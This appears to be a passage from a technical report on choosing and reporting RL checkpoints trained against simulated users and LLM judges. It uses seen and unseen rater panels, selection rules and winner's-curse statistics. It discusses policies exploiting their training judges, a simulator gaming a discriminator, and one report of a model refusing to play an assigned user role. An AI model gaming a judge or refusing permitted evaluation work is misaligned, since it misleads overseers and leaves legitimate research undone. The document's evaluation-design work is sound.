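*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares a seen and an unseen judge for written instructions. Gemini 3 Flash graded peer reviews of ten scientific papers written by a small Llama model, and a language model then rewrote the reviewer's instructions to address the criteria that Gemini had marked as unmet. Gemini's scores for the reviews rose from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 for instructions written by an expert. GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the rewriting, graded a new set of reviews, and its scores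 rose from 0.58 to 0.74, below its 0.78 for the expert's instructions. Both judges scored the revised instructions above the originals, but only Gemini scored them above the expert's. Neither judge's scores clearly separate the revised and expert instructions, and the use of new reviews may account for some of the difference between the judges.

The judge's prompt can overfit in the same way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned the prompt on 15 code directories until the judge's labels exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, they matched 51.9% of the time.

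### When a seen rater is worth including

A reasonable argument for the all-rater mean is that every additional rater reduces noise, which can lead to the wrong choice of checkpoint as easily as bias can. Cawley and Talbot argue that low variance matters at least as much as lack of bias in a score used for selection. Such a score can be wrong by any constant amount, as long as it is highest for the best model.

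Asking the unseen raters several times is a poor substitute for adding more of them. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, the spread between three judges' scores was two to four times the spread when one judge scored the same answer repeatedly. Part of the spread between judges came from consistent differences in strictness, which would cancel when comparing checkpoints, so adding a rater helps less than these figures suggest. Still, repeated scoring reduces only a judge's random error. Sunkavalli describes it as sharpening a biased estimate.

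The training rater may also be the best judge available. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs with a strong verifier, the verifier's score and the unseen panel's score both peaked near the end, so including the verifier in the mean would have done little harm to the choice of checkpoint. But Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers does not show how reliable it will remain in training. Raychev and colleagues compared two versions of a 4-billion-parameter judge. On pairs of human-written stories, the trained version agreed with the reference judge 83.2% of the time and the original 60.0%. The policy trained with the more accurate version peaked much higher, but at step 460 the reference judge rated it at 501 and the other policy at 542.

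A simple calculation shows when the reduction in noise is worth the bias. Suppose there are k seen and m unseen raters. Each measures the difference between two checkpoints with an independent random error of standard deviation σ, and the unseen raters are right on average. Let b be the true seen–unseen gap between the checkpoints. Including the seen raters with equal weight reduces the expected squared error only if

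b² < σ²(1/k + 1/m)

A developer can estimate the gap by subtracting the unseen raters' change from the seen raters' change, and the right-hand side is also the variance of that estimate. Pooling therefore helps only when the true gap is smaller than the estimate's standard error, and a gap that small is hard to distinguish from zero.

In the worked example, C, D and E measure changes of −5, −2 and −6 points, which suggests a σ of about 2.1, though three raters give only a rough estimate. Pooling would help only if the true gap were below about 1.9 points, and the measured gap is 17.3. If there were no gap, adding A and B would reduce the standard error of the measured change from about 1.2 points to 0.9. That possible benefit is small compared with the 6.9 points of bias they add here, and it shrinks further if raters share errors. By Afrin and Shihab's formula for the variance of a mean,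 going from three raters to five cuts the variance by 40% when their errors are independent, but by only 10% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

Equal weighting is not the only way to include A and B. Under the same assumptions, the weight on the seen mean that minimises the expected squared error is

(σ²/m) / (b² + σ²/k + σ²/m)

This gives the seen raters 40%, their ordinary share, when there is no gap, and about 0.5% when the gap is 17.3 points. A developer needs separate results for seen and unseen raters to estimate b, and once they have those results, they have little reason to rely on the pooled mean.

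The gap between neighbouring checkpoints is usually much smaller than the gap between steps 400 and 800. The mean over all raters may therefore be a sensible way to choose between steps 400 and 420 but a poor way to judge whether the second half of a run helped.

### A second judge for one training run

No published study appears to measure this leak directly for a panel of simulated raters. The closest measurements come from domain generalisation, where researchers train a model on some kinds of data, such as photographs, and test it on others, such as drawings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) distinguishes three ways to choose a model, which evaluate it on held-out examples from the training domains, on domains left out of training one at a time, or on examples from the test domain. The first assumes that training and test data are similar, and the third uses information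 that a real developer would not have.

*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measures possible leakage by the difference in test accuracy between models chosen on the test domain and models chosen on the training domains. It finds that the difference shrinks with more test domains, because it is harder to find a model that suits several at once. That leak comes from the final test, whereas a seen rater's score reflects information from training, so the size of the effect does not transfer to rater panels.

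In a case with simulated raters, Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow complex instructions, with Gemini 3 Flash supplying the reward. Every five steps, Gemini also scored the policy on 81 prompts outside the training set. They chose step 25, which had the highest mean of the ten checkpoints scored, and reported its gain on the same 81 prompts. They then had GPT-5.4-mini score the starting model and step 25.

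| | Gemini 3 Flash (seen) | GPT-5.4-mini (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.756 | 0.772 |
| Step 25 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| Gain | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| p-value | 0.032 | 0.243 |
| Answers with a perfect score | 21 → 30 | 25 → 26 |

The two judges gave step 25 the same mean score, but the gain was about 40% smaller under the unseen judge and no longer statistically significant. The average of the two gains is 0.031, which is 0.008 above the unseen judge's figure.

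Overfitting to Gemini is only one possible explanation. Both models wrote new answers for GPT-5.4-mini to score, so the answers changed along with the judge. Rao and Callison-Burch say the check cannot isolate the judge's effect. Step 25 was also the best of ten checkpoints on a small set of prompts, so some of its lead may have been luck. Rao and Callison-Burch had not fixed a selection rule in advance, and they describe their p-value as not adjusted for this selection.

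The run also differs from the worked example, where the seen raters' scores rise to the end. The validation score from Gemini, the training judge, fell to 0.629 by step 45, which was enough to reject the late checkpoints. It is unknown whether selecting by Gemini's score gave the best of the earlier checkpoints, because GPT-5.4-mini scored only step 25 and the starting model. Finding out would require both judges to score the same saved answers from all ten checkpoints.

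## Dividing raters between training, selection and reporting

Rao and Callison-Burch could have used GPT-5.4-mini to score those ten checkpoints and pick one, but they would then have needed a third judge to evaluate the chosen checkpoint. A suitable rater can be hard to find at the end of a project, because developers may already have used every model they have to write training data, debug the reward or compare early runs. They therefore need to divide up the raters before training starts.

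### The procedure

1. List the raters. For each one, record the model family and version, the prompt, any persona, the temperature, and whatever its maker has published about its training data. Include every earlier use of the rater, such as training the model that the new run starts from.
2. Try each rater on a few conversations with the starting model, and drop any that cannot do the job.
3. Assign each rater to training, selection or reporting.
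4. Write down the selection rule, including the range of settings to try, the checkpoints to compare, how to break ties, and what to do if no checkpoint qualifies.
5. Train the policy, score the saved checkpoints with the selection panel, and apply the rule.
6. Have the reporting panel score the chosen checkpoint and the starting model, once, on prompts that played no part in training or selection.
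7. Publish the scores from both panels, together with the rule and the number of checkpoints compared.

A short trial of the raters can prevent a wasted evaluation. Phan and colleagues tested five agents on a persuasion task with Claude Opus 5 as the user. Claude refused to play the part, so every agent scored zero regardless of its ability. On a selection panel, a rater like this would lower every checkpoint's mean score by the same proportion, so the same checkpoint would still have the highest mean. But if developers selected the checkpoint with the highest minimum score, all the checkpoints would tie at zero. Developers should drop raters only for failures like this refusal, since dropping them for low scores would make the panel more lenient.

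It is less obvious which raters should go in which group. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), which tests medical prediction models in unfamiliar environments, describes setting aside one environment only for choosing a model. In some experiments, a misleading correlation has a strength in that environment between its strengths in training and in the final test. The equivalent for a customer-service agent would be to train with cooperative simulated customers, select with more demanding ones, and report results with those that behave most like real customers.

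There is also a case for using the most realistic simulated customers for selection, because the selection panel determines which model people get, while the reporting panel only determines how much the developer knows about it. If there are several good raters, splitting them at random between the two panels is reasonable and stops the developer from picking a lenient reporting panel.

The selection rule needs to be written down because the effects of tuning choices can be mistaken for improvements in training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a training method without a stated selection rule is incomplete. They tested nine methods for training image classifiers under the same rules, and ordinary training did as well as the specialised methods. One of their tasks was Colored MNIST, where the link between a digit's colour and its label changes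 between domains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* points out that most of the specialised methods' gains on this task disappeared once researchers stopped using the test domain to choose the model.

A written selection rule can still leak test information if it doesn't specify the range of settings to search. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* warns that researchers can narrow the range beforehand to settings they already know do well on the test data.

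If a developer chooses another checkpoint because the reporting score is disappointing, they have used the reporting panel for selection and need new raters to score the new checkpoint. Selection panels also become less useful as developers reuse them across runs.

### What each selection rule assumes

| Rule | Works if | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Seen raters on new prompts | the policy has not learned to exploit the training raters | no extra raters |
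| Mean over unseen raters | the panel is right on average and its scales are comparable | a selection panel |
| Worst unseen rater | a low score reflects a real weakness in the policy | a selection panel, and more noise |
| Leave-one-rater-out | future raters resemble those in the pool | one extra run per rater for each setting tried |
| Threshold on one measure, choice by another | the threshold is not too high and the second measure tracks quality | two measures and a fallback |
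| Last checkpoint | the developer chose a suitable length for the run | nothing at selection time |
| Selection by the final test raters | only useful as a reference point | the reporting panel |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz distinguished methods for image classifiers that correspond to three of these rules: seen raters on new prompts, leave-one-rater-out, and selection by the final test raters.

Using seen raters is less safe than the comparison with image classifiers suggests. A photograph held out of training still has a correct label, which can show that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. An answer to a new prompt has no such label, so it can be judged only by the same rater that was used in training.

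Choosing the model with the highest mean score across unseen raters is a sensible default. Choosing the one with the highest minimum score makes more sense when failing one kind of user would be worse than serving everyone slightly less well, as in a service for psychiatric patients. A very strict rater can dominate this second rule. Comparing each rater's gain over the starting model removes any constant strictness but not noise, and the lowest of several noisy scores is less reliable than their mean.

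A threshold lets a developer use seen raters while limiting their influence. A checkpoint must reach a certain score with the seen raters, and the unseen raters then choose among those that qualify. In the earlier invented example, the seen raters A and B gave mean scores of 70, 76.5 and 83 at steps 400, 600 and 800, while the unseen raters preferred the earliest step. With a threshold of 70, the unseen raters pick step 400. With a threshold of 75, they pick step 600, and with 80, only step 800 is left, which is the worst of the three. Scoring above the threshold gives a checkpoint no further advantage, but a high threshold can restore the full bias from selecting with seen raters. The developer should set the threshold at the lowest acceptable level, before seeing any results.

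Keeping the last checkpoint requires no selection panel, but the choice depends on how long the run was. In Zeng and colleagues' retail test, a run of 600 steps would have stopped near the peak, while a much longer one would have ended well below it.

Selecting the checkpoint that the reporting panel scores highest shows how much a better selection rule could have improved the result, because no other rule can get a higher score from that panel with the same checkpoints. A developer should only try this after publishing the main result, and should label it clearly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 looks at the test domain per method and considered only the final checkpoint of each run. They note that the limit can make the result too low because fewer settings are compared. The score is therefore an upper bound only if the other rules choose from the same candidates. *Domain Generalization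 through Meta-Learning* (2024), a survey, warns that the test sample can also skew the result, making it too optimistic if the sample is easy or unrepresentative and too pessimistic if it is hard.

For image classifiers, the advantage of choosing a model on the test data is usually small. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measured it on four groups of test domains from two large image collections. Models chosen separately for each test domain were 0.07 to 1.26 percentage points more accurate than models chosen on the training domains. This advantage shrank by 35% to 79% when a single choice had to serve three test domains, which is also a reason to have several raters on a selection panel.

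### Leave-one-rater-out with four raters

Suppose a developer has four raters, P, Q, R and S, for training and selection, and keeps a fifth, T, for reporting. The developer trains four policies, leaving a different one of these four raters out of training each time, and has the omitted rater score that policy's checkpoints. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rater left out | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 |
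|---|---|---|---|
| P | 62 | 67 | 66 |
| Q | 58 | 63 | 59 |
| R | 65 | 66 | 68 |
| S | 60 | 64 | 55 |
| Mean | 61.3 | 65.0 | 62.0 |

Step 400 has the highest mean, so the developer trains a fifth policy with all four raters, stops it at step 400, and keeps that policy.

This takes five runs instead of one. A run took about three days in Suh and colleagues' set-up, so five would take about two weeks on the same hardware. Comparing more stopping points adds little computation, because each run already includes the checkpoints. Each additional setting, such as a second learning rate, adds four runs.

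The mean of 65.0 comes from four policies other than the finished one, each trained with three raters. It estimates how well this training procedure prepares a policy for a rater not used in its training. The finished policy, which the developer intends to release, was trained with P, Q, R and S, so only T can test it as an unseen rater. Its best stopping point may also differ from those of the other four, because each rater supplies a quarter of its reward instead of a third and no two runs are exactly alike.

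Even as an estimate of the procedure, the mean depends on a strong assumption, which in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version is that the training and test domains are drawn from one wider population. Four raters that a developer happened to have may not represent the policy's future raters or users.

*Domain Generalization through Meta-Learning* cautions that when researchers leave out only one domain, the result depends heavily on which one. A developer who leaves out only one rater to save money runs the same risk. In the example, a developer who left out only R would have chosen step 600, where S's score was nine points lower than at step 400.

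Adding a commercial model to the selection panel will often be cheaper than four more training runs. Leave-one-rater-out is therefore most useful when raters are scarce, for example when each is a user simulator that took weeks to build.

### When there are few raters

Every rater a developer uses for training leaves one fewer for testing. Adding a rater to training may still be worthwhile, because a phrase that draws a hint from one simulated customer may not work on another. Training with both reduces the policy's incentive to learn that phrase.

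A developer can measure this benefit by training one policy with rater A and another with A and B, then scoring both with an unseen rater, C. If the second policy scores better, the developer has a reason to use B for training instead of keeping it as a tester. Because C's scores influence how the policy is trained, C can then serve on the selection panel but not the reporting panel.

A better training rater may help more than an additional one. Replacing GPT-5.5 as the training rater with MIMESIS, the simulator that Phan and colleagues built, raised their agent's mean score with nine unseen users from 26.1 to 29.5 without using up any test raters.

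With three raters, the simplest division is to use one for training, one for selection and one for reporting. With two, one should train and the other report, and the developer has to choose the checkpoint another way, for example by fixing the run length in advance or using a signal that needs no rater, such as Mahmoud and colleagues' self-internalization gap. A developer with only one rater needs people, or tasks with checkable answers, to measure the result.

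These numbers apply separately to user simulators and judges. If training uses one of each, a complete three-way split takes six models, or three if each can do both jobs. A developer with too few models should decide which role is more likely to cause overfitting and hold out models for that role. For instance, if an agent's reward is an exact check of a database, it makes sense to use all the available models as simulated customers.

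### What counts as unseen

A rater is a model with a particular version, prompt, persona and temperature. A developer can change any of these and call the result a new rater, but the change improves the test only if it removes errors that the policy could have learned to exploit.

Changing the temperature is the weakest way to make a held-out rater differ from the training rater, because the samples still come from the same model. Testing with such a rater is close to reusing the training rater.

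A new prompt can correct errors caused by the old wording, such as giving too much weight to length, but it cannot supply knowledge the judge lacks. If a policy has learned to make a false medical claim that the judge believes, the claim will probably get credit under both prompts.

A new persona changes what a simulated user wants and how patient the user is. Varying personas is useful for testing whether a policy can handle different people, but only as one model plays them. Phan and colleagues cite evidence from RealUserSim, an earlier benchmark, that hand-written instructions about behaviour make simulated users exaggerate it, in ways that depend on the underlying model. A patient customer and an angry one may therefore still share habits if the same model plays both.

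New versions of a model used in training are harder to classify. GPT-5.6 counts as unseen for the agent that Phan and colleagues trained with GPT-5.5. If familiarity with the older version helped, that agent should have done unusually well with GPT-5.6. It scored 26.9, slightly above its average of 26.1 across the nine users. But the agent trained with MIMESIS led it by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, compared with 3.4 on average, so there is no clear sign that familiarity helped. This comparison is weak because GPT-5.5 also served as the judge in training MIMESIS, so it indirectly influenced the other agent too.

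A version update can change a judge's scores considerably, as Sunkavalli found with Claude Sonnet. But a stricter judge can still make the same mistakes about which of two answers is better.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on versions of a rater in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*. They trained a user simulator, UserLM-2.0, so the policy was itself a simulated user. Part of its reward came from a discriminator, a small model trained to tell real users from simulated ones. When they kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 steps by writing longer messages and taking fewer turns. They therefore retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on recent and older conversations.

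Checkpoints that fooled one version of the discriminator mostly fooled earlier versions too, while later versions mostly identified them as simulated. An older version of a training rater is therefore likely to be a poor test. A newer version can be a demanding test if it was trained on the policy's own output, but it is no longer held out once it supplies a reward.

The starting model can also carry information about the held-out domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* examines classifiers that start from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the test domain was photographs, training only the last layer gave 97.7% accuracy and training the whole network gave 97.4%. For sketches, the figures were 45.9% and 77.1%. The high accuracy on the supposedly unseen photographs came mostly from the earlier training on ImageNet.

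A policy can similarly score well with an unseen rater because its starting model already did. The reporting panel should therefore score the starting model as well. The difference between the two scores measures what the new training added, but it doesn't show whether the starting model had learned to please that rater in an earlier round.

Describing a rater as an "unseen persona" or "unseen version" is more informative than just calling it "held-out". A model from another family is usually the most independent test a developer can easily arrange, but even models from different families can share errors.

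### Selection in recent papers

Recent papers often separate prompts more carefully than raters. Park and colleagues and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* both used the same rater for training and selection, as Suh and colleagues, Bhattarai and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch did in the runs described earlier. Gul and colleagues used a threshold.

| Paper | Training signal | Choice | Outside check |
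|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | untuned copy of the starting model as judge | same judge, new questions | four public benchmarks |
| *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, chat task | ArmoRM, a reward model | ArmoRM, validation prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Gul and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B as judge, plus a discriminator | training judge as threshold, then similarity to human conversations | another judge, new discriminators and an AI-text detector |

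Park and colleagues used a fixed rule to avoid picking a checkpoint by hand. They had compared the judge's decisions with their own labels on 100 answers, and the two agreed on 80. If two checkpoints tie, they take the later one, which they consider more conservative because it has learned more from the training signal. If the policy may be exploiting the judge, the earlier checkpoint would be safer.

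The final test is much more independent of training. Three of the four benchmarks measure accuracy against known answers, and GPT-4.1 grades the fourth. On the three accuracy benchmarks, the chosen 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models beat their starting models by averages of 5.4 and 5.5 percentage points. This is good evidence that the training worked, but checking whether the judge picked the best checkpoints would require outside scores for the ones it rejected.

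*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* compares training methods and tunes them equally, trying 54 combinations of settings and training data per method for each pairing of a starting model and a chat dataset. The paper uses separate prompts for selection and reporting, which protects the reported score from luck but not from ArmoRM's biases.

For a Llama model trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, ArmoRM's uncorrected score was higher for SimPO, a rival method, than for the paper's own method (0.1539 against 0.1504). The outside check was AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with a different judge, where SimPO had a win rate of 39.2% and the paper's method 65.6%. After corrections for answer length, the paper's method was ahead on both measures, but its lead on AlpacaEval 2 shrank from 26.4 percentage points to 2.8. Much of the disagreement was therefore about length, and scoring new prompts with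 ArmoRM alone would not have revealed it.

Gul and colleagues wanted a simulated user that communicates everything in its task while sounding like a person. They evaluated the policy every 25 steps of a 156-step run. A checkpoint first had to cover at least 85% of the task's sub-goals, according to the training judge. They chose this threshold because real conversations scored 85.6% with the same judge. Among the checkpoints that passed, they selected the one whose message lengths and numbers of turns were closest to those of real users.

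The final choice therefore came from a comparison with human data that did not directly supply the reward. This comparison takes little compute and needs no additional model, but it is rough, since a simulator can match the length of human messages without sounding human. In one comparison run, which had no reward for covering the task, no checkpoint reached 85% coverage, so Gul and colleagues chose the more human-like of the two checkpoints with the highest coverage. A developer should write down this kind of fallback before the run.

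The final test used GPT-5.6-Luna as the coverage judge in place of the training judge. Under the new judge, coverage was 88.0% for UserLM-2.0 and 96.0% for real users. A threshold that appeared to match human performance under the training judge was thus well short of it under the new one. The simulator may have exploited the training judge, but that judge may also have missed much of what real users said. The test also used different conversations, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

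Gul and colleagues also tested naturalness with two newly trained discriminators and Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. One discriminator specialised in UserLM-2.0's own conversations, and the other was trained on many simulators. After reinforcement learning, the average score fell from 25.3 to 9.4 on the specialised discriminator and from 50.7 to 36.1 on the general one, but rose from 50.7 to 59.2 on Pangram. They counted a conversation as natural if any one of the three gave it at least 50%. By that rule, the share of natural conversations rose from 68.2% to 71.8%, even though two of the three average scores fell.

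## Chance, small panels and repeated looks at held-out scores

Even when every rater on the selection panel is unseen, the winning checkpoint's score is too high on average, because selection favors checkpoints that scored well partly by luck. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

### The best of twenty equal checkpoints

Suppose a run produces 20 checkpoints that are equally good, each completing the user's task in 60% of conversations. A developer tests each one in 200 conversations with unseen raters. The standard error of a success rate is

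√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035

or about 3.5 percentage points. About two thirds of the checkpoints will score between 56.5% and 63.5%, and a few will fall outside that range. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the true rate. The developer can therefore expect the winner to score about 66.5%, although no checkpoint is better than 60%.

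The same calculation gives the expected excess, in percentage points, for other numbers of checkpoints and conversations.

| Checkpoints compared | 200 conversations each | 2,000 conversations each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 8.7 | 2.7 |

In a real run, the errors are seldom independent. If every checkpoint answers the same 200 prompts, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and neighbouring checkpoints tend to give similar answers. Error shared by all checkpoints cannot affect which one wins. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the expected excess in the winner's score is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 checkpoints scores about 4.6 points too high on average, and at 0.9 about 2 points.

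Picking a lucky checkpoint does users no harm if all the checkpoints are equally good, although the published score will be too high. If the checkpoints differ in quality, the developer also gets some real improvement. Suppose the true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. With noise added, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints scores about 7.5 points above the average. By the formula that Gao and colleagues gave for noisy rewards, quality accounts for a quarter of that lead, so the chosen checkpoint is really about 1.9 points better than average.

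Correcting the winner's score does not make the choice of winner more reliable. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a paper on the winner's curse in model leaderboards, simulates two models on 500 tasks, with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% in one case and 50% and 60% in the other. Its correction reduces the inflation in the winner's score, but the nearly tied models remain hard to rank. By a normal approximation, the better model scores higher only about 56% of the time when the gap is half a point, and more than 99% of the time when the gap is ten points.

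### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Researchers can measure the winner's curse by choosing a checkpoint on half of a test and scoring it on the other half. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* describes this experiment on 75 runs in which models learned from example answers, mostly in mathematics, without a reward or a rater. The researchers split the test questions at random 200 times and picked the most accurate checkpoint on one half. That checkpoint beat the run's last checkpoint by an average of 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half (95% interval −0.22 to 0.34), so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

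More validation data slightly improved the choice of checkpoint. In 60 of the mathematical runs, increasing the validation set from 32 examples to a little over 300 raised the chosen checkpoint's accuracy on independent questions by 0.32 points. In 12 new runs on commonsense questions, increasing it from 32 examples to 1,024 raised accuracy by 0.87 points. Even with the larger sets, the researchers could not show that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one.

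The number of candidates matters as well as the size of the test. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, trained neural networks to recognise emotions from recordings of people's brain activity as they watched film clips. They saved 80 checkpoints per run and chose the one that was most accurate on three clips. For one of their two networks, comparing all 80 checkpoints instead of five raised the winner's score on those clips by 6.24 points, but changed its score on three other clips from the same session by −1.24 points (interval −2.67 to 0.26).

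The extra candidates helped more in a second experiment, which trained the network on one session and chose checkpoints on part of another. Across three datasets, comparing 80 checkpoints instead of five raised the same network's score by 8 to 9 points on the clips used for choosing and by 2.8 to 4.5 points on other clips from that session. When Suo and colleagues instead chose the checkpoint on a separate validation session, the extra candidates brought no clear gain. The chosen checkpoints may have suited the particular session used to select them. Similarly, a checkpoint could do better in new conversations with the selection panel but not with a different panel.

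Roth (2026) ran 29 experiments on leakage in 2,047 tabular datasets for *Which Leakage Types Matter?* Roth measured the effects in AUC, a score for how well a classifier separates two classes (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Picking the best of ten configurations by test score gave an AUC 0.040 higher on average than picking one at random, and the difference was positive for 92% of datasets. Part of that difference is a real gain, because some configurations are better than others.

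Comparing configurations with random seeds helps separate luck from real gains. Seeds set the random choices in training, so the best of ten seeds has little real advantage over the rest. With 50 rows of data, Roth found an excess of 0.115 for configurations and 0.137 for seeds. With 10,000 rows, it was still 0.039 for configurations but only 0.005 for seeds. The results for the largest sample sizes came from a smaller group of datasets, but the pattern is what we would expect if luck fades with more data and real differences remain. Using the test data only to decide when to stop training added 0.008 on average.

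Larger drops have occurred in reinforcement learning, under less controlled conditions. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool and initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. The best checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on NQ, two sets of factual questions, but only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions from each. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks on the larger samples. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% interval is ±16.3 points with 36 questions and ±4.4 points with 500.

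Those drops may not be entirely due to selection. Two separate evaluations of this model, both with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not determined which is right, and suggests the gap may come from differences in the test questions, the search tool or the way the program extracted answers.

### Two cases with little inflation

Selecting checkpoints on the test data sometimes inflates scores very little. Pham, Brahmanage and colleagues (2026), in *JAXNAVISIM*, trained models to steer simulated ships through the Singapore Strait. They had chosen checkpoints by their scores on the test set, which covered October to December. They then repeated the choice using only October's data and scored both sets of models on November and December. Across 28 combinations of method and region, selection on the test data raised the share of voyages that reached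 their goal by an average of 0.19 points, ranging from −0.17 to 1.15. The choice of checkpoint accounted for 0.13 points in the runs where they could isolate it.

Each run had only ten candidate checkpoints, and the largest region had 5,080 voyages in November and December. At a success rate of 90%, the standard error for that many voyages is about 0.4 points, so selection could gain little from chance. Keeping the last checkpoint, however, cost one method 11 to 22 points in three of the four regions, because most of its runs there deteriorated late in training. Selecting on October's data avoided those checkpoints too. Policies trained against simulated raters can also deteriorate late, so the last checkpoint's good performance in supervised fine-tuning is not a reason to skip selection.

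Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, trained small add-ons that make a model describe a behaviour hidden in it by earlier training. A language-model judge decided whether each description matched the behaviour, and the main score was the share of 100 prompts that produced at least one match in five attempts. For each behaviour, they split the prompts in half at random 200 times, each time using one half to choose among eight checkpoints and the other to score the chosen one. The average score on the scoring halves was within 0.003 of the reported score for every behaviour.

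This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because a checkpoint that wins nearly every split must have an average over the other halves close to its score on all 100 prompts. The most frequent winner matched the reported checkpoint for six of seven behaviours, which is more reassuring because a checkpoint with only a lucky lead would not win so consistently. But the same judge scored both halves, so the test can't show whether another judge would have scored the same checkpoint highest.

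### Noise over conversations and noise over raters

A panel's mean score is uncertain because the developer has sampled only some of the possible conversations and only some of the possible raters. Suppose m raters each score n separate conversations. Let τ be the standard deviation of the raters' long-run averages and σ the standard deviation of one rater's scores from conversation to conversation. If the raters are independent, the variance of the panel's mean is

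variance = τ²/m + σ²/(mn)

More conversations reduce only the second term. The table shows the standard deviation of the mean for the invented values τ = 5 and σ = 20 on a 100-point scale.

| Raters, m | Conversations per rater, n | Total conversations | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 200 | 1,200 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 100 | 600 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 50 | 600 | 1.7 |

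With three raters, collecting ten times as many conversations barely reduces the standard deviation. Doubling the raters reduces it by almost a third, or by about a quarter if the developer divides the original 600 conversations among all six. Under this formula, adding raters always reduces the standard deviation for a fixed number of conversations, but each new rater takes time to set up and check. If all raters score answers to the same prompts, the difficulty of those prompts adds a third term to the formula, which shrinks with more prompts but not with more raters.

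When a developer compares two checkpoints, constant differences in strictness cancel, so τ should measure only how much the raters disagree about the change from one to the other. This τ can be small even when the raters' scores are far apart.

Rater noise also adds to the winner's curse. If the raters' individual reactions vary independently from one checkpoint to the next, with τ = 5, the winner of 20 equally good checkpoints scores about 5.6 points too high with three raters and 200 conversations each. Using ten times as many conversations would reduce that only to 5.4, while doubling the number of raters would reduce it to 4.0. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real figures would be lower, but the comparison between conversations and raters would be similar.

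To expose this error, the developer has to choose with some raters and score with others. Choosing on half the conversations and scoring on the rest doesn't expose it, because the same raters score both halves.

### How a held-out panel becomes a training signal

The discussion so far has covered a developer who looks at the panel's scores once, to choose among finished checkpoints. In practice, developers look at the scores after every run and use them to decide what to try next. The scores are never used directly to update the policy, but they still affect it through the developer's choices of reward, settings and training data.

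Keeping every change that raises a held-out score can inflate that score much faster than choosing the best of several finished checkpoints. Suppose a developer tries 20 small changes, none of which makes the policy better for users in general. Because of the particular raters and prompts, each change shifts the panel's score up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of one point. Keeping only the best of the 20 would raise the score by about 1.9 points. If the developer instead keeps every change that raised the score, about ten remain, each worth about 0.8 points on average. If their effects add up, the panel's score rises by about 8 points, but a new panel with new prompts would show no gain on average.

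Each decision was reasonable, and the developer may honestly describe the panel as held out, since no training program used its scores. Rerunning the test with the same raters and prompts would not reveal the problem, because the gain comes from stable quirks and would reappear.

The choice of metric can also depend on earlier results. Verma compared several ways of stabilising reinforcement learning in one kind of model. One method had the highest validation accuracy at step 40, but its record did not cover the full 100 steps. Another reached the highest training reward over the 100 steps. A developer who sees both results before choosing a metric can make either method the winner. Verma recommends fixing the metric and the length of the comparison in advance, with a held-out score as the main measure.

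### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies how to reuse held-out data safely. Standard corrections for multiple testing work if a researcher lists every comparison in advance, but they fail when each comparison depends on earlier results, as in tuning settings or deciding when to stop. An older simulation by the statistician David Freedman illustrates the problem. It starts with variables unrelated to the outcome, keeps those that look significant, and fits a new model to them on the same data. The new model then appears to find significant relationships.

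Dwork and colleagues limit what the researcher learns from the held-out data. In their method, Thresholdout, the researcher submits a measure, such as a model's accuracy, and a program compares its average on the training data with its average on the held-out data. If the two averages are close, the program reports only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out average with random noise added. For a held-out set of n independent samples, the number of measures the program can check grows exponentially with n, as long as the number of times the researcher overfits grows no faster than n². *The Generic Holdout* (2018) treats this limit as a weakness and proposes a different mechanism for confirming findings before publication.

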